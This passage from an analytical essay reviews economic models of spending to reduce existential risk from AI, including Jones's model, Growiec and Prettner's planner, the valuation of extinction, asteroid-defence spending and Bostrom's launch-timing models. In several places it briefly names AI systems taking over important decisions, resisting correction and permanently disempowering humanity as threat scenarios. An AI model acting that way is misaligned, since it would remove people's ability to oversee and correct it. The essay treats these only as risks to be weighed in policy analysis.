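The parameter α is calculated from T and ξ as α = −T × ln(1 − ξ), which gives 6.93 in the baseline. Jones fixes risk aversion at 2 and discounts by 1% a year. He also reduces *V*, because an average 40-year-old American, who now has 40 years left to live, will have only 30 when the danger arrives. After the discounting and this reduction, *V* is about 122.

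In the baseline, spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones first solves the problem with a linear approximation:

s ≈ φδ<sub>0</sub>V − 1/(ξT) = 0.60 − 0.20 = 40%

The 0.60 is what people would pay to remove the removable half of the risk, and the 0.20 is a deduction for the imperfect effect of the money. The approximation is much too high because, like straight multiplication, it prices every dollar as if it were the first one given up. The exact condition is

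e<sup>αs</sup> = αφδ<sub>0</sub>V × (1 − s)<sup>2</sup>

Both sides equal about 3 when *s* is 0.158, so Jones's baseline answer is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This spending would eliminate two thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67% chance of extinction.

This is almost nine times the 1.8% from the simple product. Most of the difference comes from effectiveness, which is 0.275 in the baseline solution instead of 0.01.

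### When the model recommends spending nothing

If the first dollar isn't worth spending, no later dollar is, because each one removes less risk than the one before. So the test for spending nothing is whether a dollar of consumption is worth more than the first dollar of mitigation. With the risk function above, and with ξT in place of α, Jones gets a short rule. Spend nothing if

ξT × φδ<sub>0</sub>V < 1

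In the baseline, ξT is 5 and φδ<sub>0</sub>V is 0.6, so the product is 3 and some spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk is 0.1%, people would pay only 6% of a year's income to eliminate the half that spending can remove. The product then falls to 0.3, and the right amount to spend is zero. The right amount is also zero if spending can remove only a tenth of the baseline risk, because the product is then 0.6.

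### Counting all ten years of the cost

The baseline result conflicts with ordinary cost-benefit arithmetic. Jones's baseline assumption, stated in slides from an August 2025 talk, is that spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per American, would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction of 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000 to each person, less than a third of the cost. The recommended programme has an even lower ratio of benefit to cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000.

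The conflict comes from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. Jones sets income over the ten-year period to 1, so a single year's GDP is 0.1. A life worth 180 years of consumption is then worth 18 periods of consumption, but he enters 180. In effect, he counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one.

Dividing by ten lowers the value in the test for spending nothing from 3 to 0.3, so the model's optimal spending in the baseline is zero. Without the shortcut of replacing α with ξT, the first dollar of mitigation brings 42 cents of benefit.

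The share of income worth spending depends on the product of the risk and the value of life, so dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's percentages are therefore correct for risks ten times as large as the ones he reports them for. The 15.8% he reports for a 1% risk is correct for a 10% risk, and the 8.3% he reports for a 0.5% risk is correct for a 5% risk. With his baseline effectiveness, some spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and spending 1% of GDP a year becomes worthwhile at about 2.6%.

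The 1.8% should also be read differently: in consistent units, it is the total people should spend, as a share of one year's income. That is about $1,000 per person, or 0.18% of income a year for a decade, which comes to roughly $34 billion a year for the United States.

One of Jones's figures is unaffected. He says that a 1% risk over two decades could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, which is $100,000 divided by 20 years, as a share of GDP per head. This is the most that people would pay to eliminate the whole risk. It doesn't measure how much risk their money would remove.

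### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The middle column gives Jones's published answers. The last column gives the benefit of the first dollar spent on mitigation when every year's cost is counted. Where that benefit is below $1, the right amount to spend is zero.

| Assumption | Jones's answer, share of GDP a year | Benefit of the first dollar |
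|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| A fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| Four fifths of the risk is removable | 20.8% | $0.68 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 |
| $5 million a life | 8.3% | $0.21 |
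| $15 million a life | 20.2% | $0.63 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | $0.52 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | $0.26 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | $1.55 |

The share of income Jones calculates is lower than the baseline both when spending is less effective and when it is more effective. Very effective spending reduces the risk sooner, so people need less of it.

Only the last row passes the corrected test, and it is no longer present-generation accounting. It shows the case where Jones adds a future population as large as today's and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a living adult, since a newborn has about twice as many years ahead. This nearly doubles his answer. With every year's cost counted, it raises the right amount to spend from zero to about 4.9% of GDP a year. On the baseline assumptions, then, whether to spend anything depends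 on whether future people are counted, a choice that present-generation accounting is supposed to make unnecessary.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, each drawing the five parameters at random from the ranges given earlier, with every value in a range equally likely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, zero in 33.1%, and in between in fewer than 2%. Including one future generation raised the average to 18.4%. Drawing risks from 0 to 10% instead of 0 to 2%, with no future generations, raised it to 20.7%.

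Most runs no longer justify any spending once every year's cost is counted. By a rough recalculation, only about one in six does, rising to about half if the risk can be as high as 10%.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), published as a chapter by the University of Chicago Press, keeps the working paper's main conclusion of 1% or more in most scenarios, as well as its figure of 5% a year. The abstracts differ slightly on when experts expect a risk at least as large as Covid-19's, which is over "the next decade" in the March working paper and over a decade or two in the chapter.

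The case for the 1% now depends on how large the risk is. Jones chose a 1% risk as a cautious figure, well below the median answers of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. His model justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk is 5%, but nothing on Ord's estimate, which comes to about 1% per decade for AI. Lashkari gives reasons to be wary of the survey, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who thought that many of the questions took an existential-risk perspective for granted. The survey answers also aren't forecasts for the next ten years specifically, and some of the risk they describe is a permanent loss of control that people would survive.

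### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones supports his conclusion by citing the response to Covid-19 as a precedent. The disease killed about 0.3% of the population, and Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths. He suggests that a similar effort could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

The 4% loss of output came from people staying at home to protect themselves and governments closing businesses, not from a decision about how much safety to buy. Jones admits there is little sense that it was the right amount. Hall, Jones and Klenow thought it worth paying 28%, a share seven times as large, to avoid the deaths altogether.

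The two percentages also shouldn't be compared directly, because the 0.3% is the death rate that remained after people changed their behaviour, while the 4% paid for the deaths they avoided. To calculate what Americans were willing to pay per unit of risk reduction, we would need to know how many more would have died without the precautions. If the precautions prevented another 0.3% from dying, Americans paid 4% of GDP to reduce the risk by 0.3 percentage points, but if they prevented 1%, the cost per percentage point was about a third as much.

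The loss also happened roughly once, and 4% of one year's GDP spread over the ten years of Jones's baseline is 0.4% a year. At the end of his August slides, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending a similar share, a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. The precedent does not support spending 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade.

Lashkari objects that Covid deaths happened to identifiable people and that the costs of preventing them were well defined, neither of which is true of AI. People who stayed at home during Covid also mainly protected themselves, whereas one country's spending against extinction protects everyone, as Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk*. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP, on mitigating and preventing it, and its probabilities are easier to predict than those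 of AI risk.

### What would the money buy?

No measurement supports the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and the simulations don't support it either. They draw ξ evenly from 0 to 0.99, which gives an average near 0.5 only because 0.5 is the middle of the range. Someone who thought such spending was probably useless, or probably very powerful, would draw from a different range and get a different average. Jones acknowledges this in his slides, where he calls the value-of-life argument incomplete and asks how effective mitigation is.

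Jones's risk function also seems too pessimistic about small budgets. He sets its steepness by guessing what spending a whole year's GDP, $29 trillion, would achieve, and the curve then implies that the first $100 billion would lower a 1% risk by only about 12 in a million. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $41 billion to Americans. To break even, the spending would have to lower the risk by 29 in a million, which is 0.3% of the risk. Research that has received little money may well have cheap opportunities left, so the first $100 billion could easily do two or three times better than the curve implies. The $100 billion on Jones's slides is therefore easier to defend than his baseline, although it needs a more favourable assumption about effectiveness than his. Counting the gains to other countries, with the value of a life scaled to income, would also be enough to justify it,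 since this raises the benefit from $41 billion to around $160 billion.

His assumption could instead be too optimistic, because in his function spending can never make things worse. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose title claims a shortfall of more than a thousandfold, doubts this. The commenter says that people who work on reducing AI risk often accuse one another of increasing it, and that $100 billion a year could do net harm. If that is a serious possibility, the expected reduction in risk per dollar is lower than his function implies.

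The other reason is that money might not be what is needed. After the conference where Jones presented the paper, the economist Joshua Gans wrote in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI down dramatically. He expects nobody to do so, because AI is too valuable economically. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development itself, so mitigation may not be a separate item that a society can buy more of. He puts all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP. A safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would be nearly sixteen times that, and it is hard to see how so much could be spent on researchers, computers or inspectors. If slowing down is the real option, people would lose the benefits of having AI sooner, and a share of GDP is a poor way to describe that loss.

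Lashkari also asks whether a planner should average over probabilities this uncertain. Some theories of choice recommend acting on the worst probability that the evidence allows. That rule favours more spending when applied to the size of the risk, since the worst case might be 10% or higher. But it favours no spending when applied to effectiveness, because in the worst case the money achieves nothing, so it doesn't help much when both are unknown. He also mentions models in which a society learns about the danger as it adopts the technology. Early spending would then have a second benefit, because society would learn from small trials how well safeguards work before committing a percentage point of GDP to them.

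### A planner who looks ahead forever

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives the largest figures in this literature. It estimates the share of consumption that a benevolent planner would give up every year from now on to eliminate existential risk from AI. The share is at least 10% for low estimates of the risk. It rises to 87.5% for a 10% chance of immediate extinction, assuming a 3% discount rate and AI-driven economic growth of 30% a year.

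Jones models a single danger that either strikes at the end of the period or passes. Growiec and Prettner also allow the danger to come later. They divide the path to catastrophe into four events, each with its own probability: transformative AI arrives, it takes over the important decisions, its goals conflict with human flourishing, or its goals are good at first but it resists correction when they turn out to be wrong. In the case behind the 10%, there is a 1% chance of extinction at takeover and, if humanity survives, another 1% chance 50 years later. Depending on growth and the discount rate, the planner pays between 12% and 98% of consumption a year to eliminate both risks.

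This planner maximises welfare over an infinite horizon, discounted at between 0.2% and 5% a year, so people born in the 22nd century count, though for less than people alive today. The claim that "even low risks justify paying 10%" is therefore different in kind from Jones's, and it isn't evidence that the interests of living people are enough to justify such spending.

Still, how much the payment depends on future people varies with the discount and growth rates. When both are 5%, which gives the 12% end of the range, most of the welfare at stake falls within the next 40 years, roughly the remaining life of an average adult. Ignoring all welfare and danger after that lowers the payment only to about 11%. With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the same cutoff lowers it from 25% to 14%. At a discount rate of 0.2%, nearly all the welfare the planner wants to protect is more than 40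 years away.

Even the 11% is higher than official values of life would justify. Growiec and Prettner set the utility of death equal to that of living at a bare minimum of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum. With the logarithmic utility they use for these payments, a year of life is worth almost 11 times a year's consumption. Official American values put it between about four and a half and six times. At four and a half times, people would pay 4.5% of their consumption each year for 40 years to remove a 1% risk.

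The effect is far larger at higher risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner consider a risk aversion of 1.5 more realistic than 1, the logarithmic case. They report that a planner with a risk aversion above 1 would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction. But at 1.5, their assumptions make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. No wage study or survey finds a value close to that, so the result depends more on where they set the minimum than on how much people fear death.

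The 10% also assumes a higher risk than the estimate it is meant to reflect. Growiec and Prettner present it as what the planner would pay even on the estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%. To represent his view, they guess a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 1% chance that it then takes over, and a 1% chance of each of the two failures. They stress that these guesses are theirs, not LeCun's. But they calculate the payment from the moment of takeover, which leaves out the first two probabilities and makes the total risk about 2%. Including those probabilities makes the risk 200 times smaller. The least generous version of the planner would then pay about 0.06% of consumption a year, or $12 billion for the United States.

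That is still much more than the world has spent. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that $50 million went to work on catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and they call the underinvestment "colossal". They may be right, but their model can't establish this because it has no equivalent of Jones's effectiveness term and assumes that the planner's payment removes the whole risk. Comparing that payment with actual budgets repeats the mistake that Parson found in Posner's book.

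Growiec and Prettner describe a 2025 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell that does link safety spending to the level of risk. In the model, the risk continues every year, rising with consumption and falling with the share of output spent on safety instead of consumption. Humanity avoids eventual extinction only if that share approaches 100% fast enough. Consumption can still grow if output grows faster than the share left for consumption shrinks. But this is a condition for humanity to survive indefinitely, and people now alive need only a few more decades.

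## Is the loss of everyone equal to the sum of separate deaths?

Every total so far adds up individual deaths. Chevalier points out that Jones has to assume extinction can be valued this way to apply official values of a life to AI risk, and that the result may not match what societies are willing to pay to avoid extinction.

Suppose a pollutant kills 83 people worldwide every year, while a physics experiment has a 1-in-100-million chance each year of killing all 8.3 billion people alive. Both hazards cause 83 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, eliminating either one is worth up to $830 million a year. Some people will think this badly undervalues stopping the experiment, and others will want the government to deal with the pollutant first.

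### Reasons to value extinction above the sum

Dread is one reason to value preventing the loss of everyone above the sum of separate deaths. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reports that Posner once valued preventing extinction in 2100 at $28 million for each of 12 billion people, and chose such a high value per life to reflect the horror of the event. The total is presumably the $336 quadrillion that some articles attribute to him. Fear does harm living people, but it depends on how much they think about a danger and only loosely on how likely the danger is. A frightening film could increase the value added for dread without changing the risk, and nothing would be added for a hazard that nobody has heard of.

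People would also lose everyone they care about. That may be a reason to value all safety more highly, but it isn't specific to extinction. A mother who would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk to herself would surely pay something to remove the same risk to her children. But the sum already counts the children's lives once, and her concern for them applies just as much to the risk of a house fire.

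The end of shared projects makes the loss of everyone worse than the sum of separate deaths. Scientists, parents and campaigners work on things they expect others to continue, and extinction would end all of that work, while 83 scattered deaths would leave almost all of it intact. Kent lists what else would disappear with the Earth, including every other species, the record of how life evolved, and nearly all trace of human culture apart from a few spacecraft and fading radio signals. He doesn't try to put a price on any of it. Rheinberger and Treich mention a small-scale version of the same concern. The American president and vice president don't travel together, because the country needs one of them to carry on if the other dies.

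The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that losing 200 million Americans would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. That seems right, since the survivors would be living in the ruins of their country. But this reasoning depends on there being survivors, so the case for giving extra weight to each death is clearer when a disaster kills most people than when it kills everyone.

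### Reasons to value it at the sum or below

If the pollutant's victims are random, the pollutant and the experiment are equally dangerous to any one person. Each gives her a 1-in-100-million chance of dying this year, and she loses the same life either way. If everyone cared only about their own survival, nobody would pay more to stop the experiment than to remove the pollutant, and a government that paid more would be spending people's money on a distinction none of them cared about.

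Extinction also leaves nobody to grieve. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has an unknown defect. If each takes a different plane, one will certainly die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a 1-in-4 chance that all will die, but no one will have to live without the others. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, and Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together.

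Suppose that every victim of the pollutant leaves five close mourners, and that losing someone is a tenth as bad as dying. Grief then increases the harm from the pollutant by half and adds nothing to the harm from the experiment. A catastrophe that killed exactly 5 billion people would be even worse in this respect, because nearly all of the 3.3 billion survivors would be bereaved. Counting grief therefore narrows the gap between a global catastrophe and extinction, although counting shared projects widens it.

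### Catastrophe aversion and fairness

Economists call a planner catastrophe averse if, among hazards with the same expected deaths, she prefers the one whose death toll varies less. A catastrophe-accepting planner has the opposite preference. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral because it does not account for whether the deaths occur together or separately.

Kent's comparison between a tiny extinction risk and 120 certain deaths assumes that a planner should not be catastrophe accepting. He defends this by pointing out that people buy insurance and that investors demand higher returns for riskier investments. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a person who loses money suffers more from each further dollar as she has less left. In a catastrophe, every death falls on a different person, who loses one life however many others die. According to Rheinberger and Treich, economists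 who study climate catastrophes similarly treat society as a single person facing a fall in consumption.

A planner can still choose to be catastrophe averse. Rheinberger and Treich discuss a formula from Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* If each survivor has a utility of 1 and each dead person a utility of 0, the formula gives *n* survivors a value of

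W = (1/ε) × (1 − (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>)

When ε is positive, each additional survivor adds a little less than the one before. With two people and an ε of 0.1, one survivor is worth 1 and two are worth 1.9. If one person is certain to die and the other to live, the value is 1. If a coin toss decides whether both live or both die, the average value is 0.95. The planner gains 0.90 by preventing the certain death and 0.95 by preventing the coin toss, so she would pay about 6% more to prevent the coin toss.

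The same ε gives absurd results for the whole world. Fifty survivors would be worth 99.5% as much as 8.3 billion, so a disaster that spared only fifty people would count as almost no loss. To avoid this, ε has to be around one divided by the population. At exactly that value, extinction is 1.7 times as bad as the sum of separate deaths, and if ε is twice as large, it is 3.2 times as bad. We have no evidence for which value to use. The formula also makes the value of saving one person depend on how many strangers are alive, which Rheinberger and Treich say many scholars consider a serious problem.

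Catastrophe aversion can conflict with fairness as well. Suppose one worker faces a 20% risk of death and her colleague faces none. Sharing the danger equally gives each a 10% risk. Expected deaths stay at 0.2, but if the risks are independent, the chance that both die rises from zero to 1%. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that making independent risks more equal always has this effect. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich object that the risks in real catastrophes are rarely independent, which limits the relevance of his result.

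The conflict largely disappears for extinction, because everyone faces the same risk and preventing extinction protects everyone equally. Refuges bring the conflict back by giving a small group a much better chance of survival than everyone else.

### What people prefer when researchers ask them

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between hazards of this kind, usually from the position of a public official. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In a survey of 222 people about safety on the London Underground, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In another study, more than 70% of several hundred students preferred reducing accidents that kill one person to reducing accidents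 that kill 300, although reducing the large ones would have lowered expected deaths by 10%.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks from counting the results. One experiment asked 53 people how to share out a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or half the islanders a 5% risk and the other half 15%. All but one chose equal risks, which counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal risks make the death toll slightly more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal risks and 2.96 with unequal ones, so the participants were almost certainly choosing fairness. Wording also affects people's choices a great deal. In a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 78% chose to gamble on saving everyone when the options described deaths, while 72% chose a guaranteed result when the options described lives saved.

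However, 22 senior French officials were strongly catastrophe averse in general, and people were catastrophe averse about accidents at nuclear power stations, a hazard they dread and can't control. AI and engineered pandemics probably resemble a nuclear accident more than a road accident in these respects.

Most of these studies involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, which makes them a poor guide to extinction. Rheinberger's study of road accidents modelled the badness of *d* deaths in one accident as *d* raised to a power, and estimated the power at 0.84. If we applied that to extinction, 8.3 billion deaths at once would count for about a fortieth of the sum, and lowering the risk by one in a million would be worth $2 billion instead of $83 billion. A power of 1.2 would make it worth $8 trillion. Nobody should base a policy on a curve fitted to accidents with a handful of victims, but the example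 shows how far a modest attitude to bunching can move the total. (Some safety regulators do weight large accidents more heavily.)

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Those who chose the second difference were counted as finding extinction uniquely bad. They made up 23% of the British sample, 19% of the American sample and 37% of Oxford students, but 86% of a small group devoted to reducing existential risk.

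The other three quarters of the British sample may still think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths. Counting only deaths, the first step accounts for 80% of the total and the second for 20%. Someone who adds an extra loss for the end of humanity will therefore call the second step greater only if that extra loss outweighs 60% of the deaths. A person who thinks extinction is one and a half times as bad as the sum of the deaths would still answer with the majority. The survey therefore gives little evidence that most people see a very large extra loss in extinction, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

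The earlier prompts that raised the British share to half or more concerned the long-term future. Living people's concern for that future could still count as altruistic willingness to pay, but it isn't a loss of their own lives.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China. About two thirds of Americans and 70% of Chinese participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the rest were neutral. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

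The American answers on spending are hard to reconcile. In one study, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When a different group ranked eight issues, extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. The median American put the chance of extinction in the next century at 5%, but thought it would need to be 30% for prevention to be the top priority. The median participant wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on prevention.

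If that money removed the whole 5% risk over a century, the cost would be about $3 million per expected death prevented at today's population and income, between the income-scaled value of $1.6 million and the uniform American value of $10 million. Participants also believed that the world already spends 2% of its income on this, at least 2,000 times Ord's estimate, and none of them had to pay. Still, these answers are no evidence that people value each life much less when everyone would die.

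### What the United States pays to stop asteroids

Chevalier looks at what the US government has spent on asteroid defence. Asteroids are a useful comparison for AI because a large one could kill everyone and a country that deflects one protects the whole world. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of nearby objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but it provided little money at first. Serious work on deflection began in 2015 with funding for DART, a spacecraft that changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022.

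Her calculation has four steps:

1. An asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation strikes about once in 700,000 years. One that could destroy a city strikes about once in 20,000 years, with a 2% chance of hitting the United States. The combined yearly risk is about 2.4 in a million.
2. She guesses that American efforts have halved this risk, which removes 12 in a million over ten years.
3. Across 340 million Americans, that prevents 4,080 expected deaths.
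4. The programme cost about $3 billion on a generous estimate, so the country paid about $0.75 million per life.

That is a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. She concludes that spending on this danger is far below what the sum of individual lives would justify.

Step 3 wrongly treats a strike on one city as fatal to all 340 million Americans. Asteroids that could destroy only a city make up two fifths of the combined risk in step 1. Even if each such strike killed a million people, a high estimate since much of the country is empty, these strikes would add almost nothing to expected deaths. Correcting the error raises the implied value of a life to $1.2 million. The table shows how this value changes under two other assumptions.

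| Assumptions | Expected American deaths prevented in ten years | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's inputs | 4,080 | $0.74 million |
| A city strike kills 1 million | 2,430 | $1.2 million |
| A city strike kills 1 million, and a large asteroid kills half of all Americans | 1,220 | $2.5 million |
| A city strike kills 1 million, a large asteroid kills all Americans, and the programme removes only a tenth of the risk from large asteroids | 490 | $6.1 million |

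The last row matters most. DART moved an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, and it is far from clear that this halved the danger from much larger ones. Chevalier calls the halving a back-of-the-envelope guess. If the programme removed only a tenth of that danger, the United States paid close to the benchmark.

Her method also assumes constant returns, meaning that another $3 billion would have removed as much risk as the first. Without that assumption, a low cost per life may only show that the risk was cheap to reduce. Someone who buys a $20 smoke alarm hasn't shown that she places little value on her life. Chevalier accepts that less favourable returns would raise the implied value, but still thinks spending is probably low.

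She offers three explanations for the shortfall. The first is that the public may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths. The surveys above give this some support, since people often prefer to prevent scattered deaths, but attitudes to asteroids are evidence against it. In a 2023 Pew survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, while 60% gave it the highest priority.

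People may instead be unable to judge risks this small. That is plausible for asteroids, because hardly anyone has an intuitive sense of 1 in 700,000. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI, since voters can't tell whether a government is spending enough when the probability is subjective. She notes that Congress and the president maintained asteroid spending in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. However, the median American in the survey by Coleman and colleagues puts the risk of extinction at 5% over the next century, so the public doesn't seem to think extinction is too unlikely to worry about. People seem to have more trouble deciding how much to spend on a risk of that size.

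Her remaining explanation is free-riding, the temptation to let other countries pay. Apart from the United States and Europe, hardly any country spends money on asteroid defence. Europe's main contribution is Hera, a mission costing about $398 million to study the results of DART. On her generous estimate, Europe spends about half as much per head as the United States, which roughly matches Europe's lower income and lower values of life.

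Free-riding can explain why the world as a whole spends too little, but it doesn't explain the $0.75 million figure well. That figure counts only American lives, and if each is worth $7.5 million, the United States had reason to spend more even if nobody else contributed. Counting everyone alive lowers the corrected cost to about $50,000 per expected death, and free-riding does help explain why no coalition formed to buy more protection at that price.

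Laboratory games suggest that such coalitions are difficult but possible. In one experiment that Rheinberger and Treich describe, six players each received €40 and had ten rounds to put money into a common fund. If the fund fell short of €120, everyone faced a 90% chance of losing what they had left. Each player could keep €20 for certain if all six gave half, compared with an average of €4 if nobody gave anything. Only half of the ten groups reached the target. In later versions, letting the players talk to one another made them much more successful.

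AI poses a difficulty that asteroids don't, because countries and companies can profit from building AI faster, while nobody can profit from bringing an asteroid closer. Chevalier warns that if the United States accepts costly limits on AI development, other countries may respond by taking greater risks. That would leave the value of a life unchanged but reduce Δ*p*, because part of the risk that a safeguard removes in one country would reappear in another.

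### Catastrophes that kill nobody

A count of early deaths leaves out catastrophes that people would survive. Schubert and colleagues included one in their study, in which everyone becomes unable to have children. Humanity would die out within a lifetime, but nobody would die early, so the expected count is zero. Living people would still pay a great deal to prevent such a catastrophe.

Permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses control of its future for good, has the same effect on the calculation. This could happen if AI systems took over the important decisions and nobody could take them back. Some versions might kill billions of people, while others might leave them alive and even comfortable. If nobody dies, the loss is zero under present-generation accounting based on the VSL.

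Published estimates of AI risk usually combine disempowerment with extinction. As Shulman and Thornley explain, Ord's 10% for the next century is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI and a 20% chance that it then destroys humanity's long-term potential. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% by 2070 also refers to existential catastrophe, and the 5% median from the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers covers both outcomes. Combining them makes sense for longtermists, since both could cost future generations nearly everything. But for an analyst who counts deaths among people now alive, these estimates mix an outcome that kills everyone with one that may kill no one.

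Shulman and Thornley nevertheless use Ord's 10% as a risk of global catastrophe. The resulting error may be smaller than it looks, because they assume that a catastrophe kills only 5 in 9 people. If 56% of AI catastrophes killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, expected deaths would match their assumption. If only a quarter killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, they would be overstating expected deaths from AI by a factor of 2.2. The AI measures in their package would then have to remove about 1/240 of Ord's AI risk to justify their cost, instead of 1/540, but that is still a small share.

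The mismatch matters more for calculations in which everyone dies. If half of the 5% in the researchers' survey is disempowerment that people survive, the remaining 2.5% is barely enough to justify any spending in Jones's model once every year's cost is included. There is a smaller error in the other direction, because estimates of existential risk exclude an AI disaster that would kill billions but allow humanity to recover.

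An analyst could also avoid the overstatement by asking what living people would pay to prevent disempowerment, instead of valuing it at zero. If they considered it as bad as losing a fifth of their remaining lives, a 1% risk of it would be equivalent to a 0.2% risk of death, and preventing it would be worth about $20,000 to someone with a VSL of $10 million. But they might care very little about losing control if daily life stayed pleasant, or they might think some forms of it worse than death. Wage studies can't measure how bad people consider it, because no job carries such a risk. Forecasters could help in the meantime by estimating deaths and loss of control separately.

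## If only living people count, do the lives AI might save count too?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from disease and old age. If advanced AI led to much better medicine, some people now alive would live longer. An analyst who counts the deaths AI might cause among living people has no good reason to ignore the deaths it might prevent among them.

Counting the lives AI might save as well as those it might end can reverse the usual advice to wait. Someone who cares mainly about future generations can accept a ten-year delay that lowers the risk of extinction, because ten years is a tiny part of the future it protects, which might last millions of years. People now alive have less time, and roughly 600 million of them would die during the delay.

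### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for arguing that extinction matters because of the people who would never live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets those people aside and asks when the living should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

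His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy if

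(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%.

The 97% threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, the threshold falls to 33%. It falls to 11% for a gain of five years and 2.4% for a gain of one. The 97% figure also assumes that a year of life in the 31st century is worth as much as one next year. If people discount later years at 3% a year, the threshold for the full 1,400 years drops to 44%. It rises to 72% if life after the launch is also twice as good.

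Bostrom has told critics that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model. The model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions. He built the later models because this one leaves so much out.

### How long to wait

The later models let people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting has a cost, because people go on dying in the meantime. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a success, ρ the discount rate, and *r* the rate at which the extinction risk falls. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

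p* = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (m<sub>0</sub> + ρ + r)

Bostrom sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> at 1/1,400. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and nobody discounts, *p*\* is about 19%. Above that level waiting does more good than harm, and below it people should launch at once.

He then adds a 3% discount rate and assumes that life is twice as good after the launch and that extra years have diminishing value. He therefore values *x* discounted years of life at *x*<sup>0.74</sup>, based on studies of how people trade length of life against risk. This reflects his observation that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. His formulas give the following delays in years, with each column adding one assumption to the one before.

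| Extinction risk if launched now | Share of the risk removed each year | Years of life only | Discounted at 3% | Later life twice as good | Extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1% | 0 | 29 | 0 | 4.4 |
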